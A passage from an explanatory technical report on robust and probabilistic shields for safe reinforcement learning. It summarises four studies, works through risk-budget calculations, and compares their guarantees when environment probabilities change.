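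The size of the allowed sets determines how adversarial the environment is. If each set contains a single distribution, the environment has no choice and the model is an ordinary MDP. If each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, the environment can pick any next state with certainty, so the model is the game from the beginning of the report and every smallest risk is either 0 or 1.

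### A robust shield learned from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the sets from data and then build a shield that limits the total risk of a run. They need a simulator that can try every action in every state, but it only has to model the part of the environment that matters for safety. The agent trains under a shield, but only after the dangerous actions have been sampled in simulation.

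The program computes a confidence interval for each probability from the samples. For all the intervals to hold with 95% confidence, it must divide the permitted 5% error among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions, an outcome that never occurred in 20 tries could still have a probability of up to 41%. After 1,000 tries without that outcome, the upper bound is about 1%.

#### Passing on a budget

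The shield tracks a risk budget, which is the risk that the agent may still take. Before each step, the agent must choose an action and assign a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, under the worst allowed probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. A state in which safety is already lost requires a budget of 1.

With a limit of 0.1, let *v* be the budget left after the agent survives the action with a crash risk of 0.06. The rule requires 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × *v* ≤ 0.1, so *v* is at most 0.043. The agent may then use the action again with a probability of up to 71%. If the crash risk is only known to lie between 0.04 and 0.08, the shield uses 0.08, and the remaining budget is at most 0.022.

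This also deals with the two courtyards. Before the gust, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to either courtyard and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5. It can then take the bad exit in the courtyard with budget 1 but must take the safe exit in the other. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the agent has to commit to an assignment before it knows which courtyard it will reach.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit under all the allowed probabilities. If the program computes the worst-case risks exactly and the safety model keeps enough detail, the shield also permits every safe policy. The guarantee holds in the real environment with 95% confidence, as long as the environment's true probabilities are in the learned sets.

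#### Which transitions exist?

Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know either the graph or a minimum probability for every existing transition. Suppose this minimum is 1%. If a move has led to the same state every time, the program can rule out other outcomes once the lower confidence bound on that state's probability exceeds 99%. For 95% confidence across a model with 1,000 transitions, this takes about 1,055 tries of that one move.

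#### Results

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Their robust shields met the required level of safety throughout. Shields that used the most likely probabilities often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate.

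With too little data, the sets could be so large that no robust shield met the limit, which happened in a slippery version of *Pac-Man*. With more data, the robust shields became less restrictive and the rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to check a small risk, so the support for the shield comes mainly from the proof.

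### Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital or a factory may have records of past decisions but no simulator and no permission to experiment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) shows how to build a shield from such records alone, assuming that the designer knows the graph, the unsafe states and the target states.

The program turns the records into an interval MDP and computes, for each action, the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches it. An existing method then improves on the policy that produced the data, restricted to actions whose computed probability of failure is below the limit. With 90% confidence, each allowed action's true probability of failure is also below the limit, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield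 doesn't account for risks already taken, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

The intervals can be very wide. They extend on either side of the estimate by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*),

where *N* is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state, and δ is the permitted error for one transition. In a model with 1,000 transitions, 90% confidence overall means δ = 0.0001. An action with 100 records then has a margin of 22 percentage points, and one with 10,000 records still has a margin of 2.2 points. Knowing the graph therefore helps a great deal, because a transition that doesn't exist has probability exactly 0.

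Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times. When data were scarce, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The difference was clearest in a *Pac-Man* game with about 118,000 states, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. In *Frozen Lake*, where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, small datasets produced policies that never reached the goal but almost always avoided the holes.

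The proof assumes that every state has an action below the limit. Where the data don't support this, the shield allows the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies. As the dataset grows, the intervals shrink, so a fixed limit allows more actions, and in some benchmarks the shielded version of the original policy became worse.

### Learning the probabilities during training

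Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has no simulator and has to gather its data in the real environment. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and assumes the probabilities stay the same. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates of the probabilities and computes a new shield.

When the agent has little data, a shield that uses the worst-case estimate of risk rates almost every action as dangerous. It can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried, and if it blocks both, the agent never gathers the data that would show that the second is safe. An optimistic shield uses the best-case estimate instead. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the worst-case shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

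Brorholt and colleagues mostly use worst-case shields, but during training they let the agent bypass the shield and take a completely random action with probability 5% at each step. In a 20-step task, 64% of training episodes contain at least one such action. Without these random actions, the agent tended to stay on the first acceptable route it found, and in two tasks it missed better ones. But a shield that the agent sometimes bypasses can't guarantee safety during training.

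Each experiment was run 100 times. In most of the five environments, the learned shields led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. With the default settings, 8.3% of the final policy's runs were unsafe in a task where it had to avoid another aircraft, compared with 0% to 4.4% in the other four environments. The limit for each decision was 5%.

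In the aircraft task, more caution did not always produce a safer policy. The agent found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data about it, so the intervals for that route became narrow. Other routes still had wide intervals and looked worse, even where they were safer. The shield then kept the agent on the route it already knew. The default method for estimating intervals has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The one method with such a guarantee needed more data and sometimes failed to produce useful intervals.

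#### Starting without a graph

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) was an earlier attempt to do without a graph. Its program learns a game from the agent's runs, merges situations that seem to behave alike, and solves the game to get a shield. Merging lets the shield block a bad action in a situation the agent has never been in, if that action turned out badly in a similar one.

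The shield treats untried moves as safe so that the agent can explore. It can therefore guarantee safety only once the learned game covers everything the real system can do. The shield reduced the number of bad training episodes in all seven benchmarks, by about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20% (from 6,996 to 5,623) in a grid with a second robot. In that grid, merging probably also ruled out some useful moves, and the final policy was safe in 73% of test runs, compared with 80% without a shield.

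### What a true adversary can do

In a robust MDP, the environment may pick a new distribution at every step based on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore holds when the probabilities change, and even against a hostile opponent, as long as every distribution stays in the learned sets.

The data, however, describe the environment at the time of collection. Suppose an engineer records 100 slips in 1,000 tries on a dry corridor, which gives an interval of roughly 8% to 12% for the probability of a slip. In cell 2 with three steps to go, the worst-case risk of walking away is 0.12² ≈ 0.014. If rain raises the probability of a slip to 30%, the actual risk is 0.09, about six times the calculated maximum.

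Collecting more data in dry weather would make this worse. After 100,000 tries, the interval would be about 9.8% to 10.2%, and the shield would allow riskier moves. Statistical intervals account for chance errors in the estimate, but not for changes in the environment. An engineer who expects rain has to collect data in the rain or widen the intervals by hand.

An adversary can exploit this. If a second drone keeps its distance while the engineer collects data, the learned model will show a low risk of collision, and the drone can attack once the shield is in use. The 95% confidence level does not protect against this, because it assumes that the samples come from the same distributions that the agent will face later. Even without an adversary, it describes the chance that the learned model is right. If the model is wrong, the limit may fail on every run.

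The shield could watch for signs of change, but it can't prove that a probability has changed. If each slip has a probability of 10%, five in a row have a probability of 0.00001, so they are strong evidence of a problem but not proof. An opponent can also behave normally until a single deviation is enough to cause a crash. Brorholt and colleagues mention earlier shields that adapt to a changing environment, but those shields need full access to a model of the environment's dynamics with adjustable parameters.

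A purely worst-case shield avoids these problems because it uses only the graph. Its guarantee still holds if rain makes slips more likely or if the second drone changes its behaviour at any time.

| Shield | What it needs | What it guarantees | If the probabilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case | the graph | no violation | guarantee still holds |
| step-by-step, exact probabilities | the graph and all probabilities | a limit on the risk of each allowed action | guarantee may fail |
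| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | a simulator, and either the graph or a minimum probability | a limit on the total risk, with 95% confidence | guarantee holds inside the learned sets |
| Galesloot and colleagues | the graph and a fixed dataset | a limit on the risk of each allowed action, with 90% confidence | guarantee holds inside the intervals |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the graph and real training runs | none with the default settings | outside the method's assumptions |
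| Waga and colleagues | real training runs | safety once the learned game covers the real system | no effect once the game covers every outcome |

The drawback of the worst-case shield is its caution, and for the corridor no such shield exists. Like a robust shield, it can also fail if the graph is missing a transition. Resilience to a set number of disturbances is a compromise when an engineer can list the possible faults but has no reliable probabilities for them.

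A designer who knows the graph can compute the worst-case shield before collecting any data. If the agent can still do its job under that shield, the probabilities don't matter. Otherwise, the designer has to accept some risk and decide how far the environment's probabilities might move from the measured ones.
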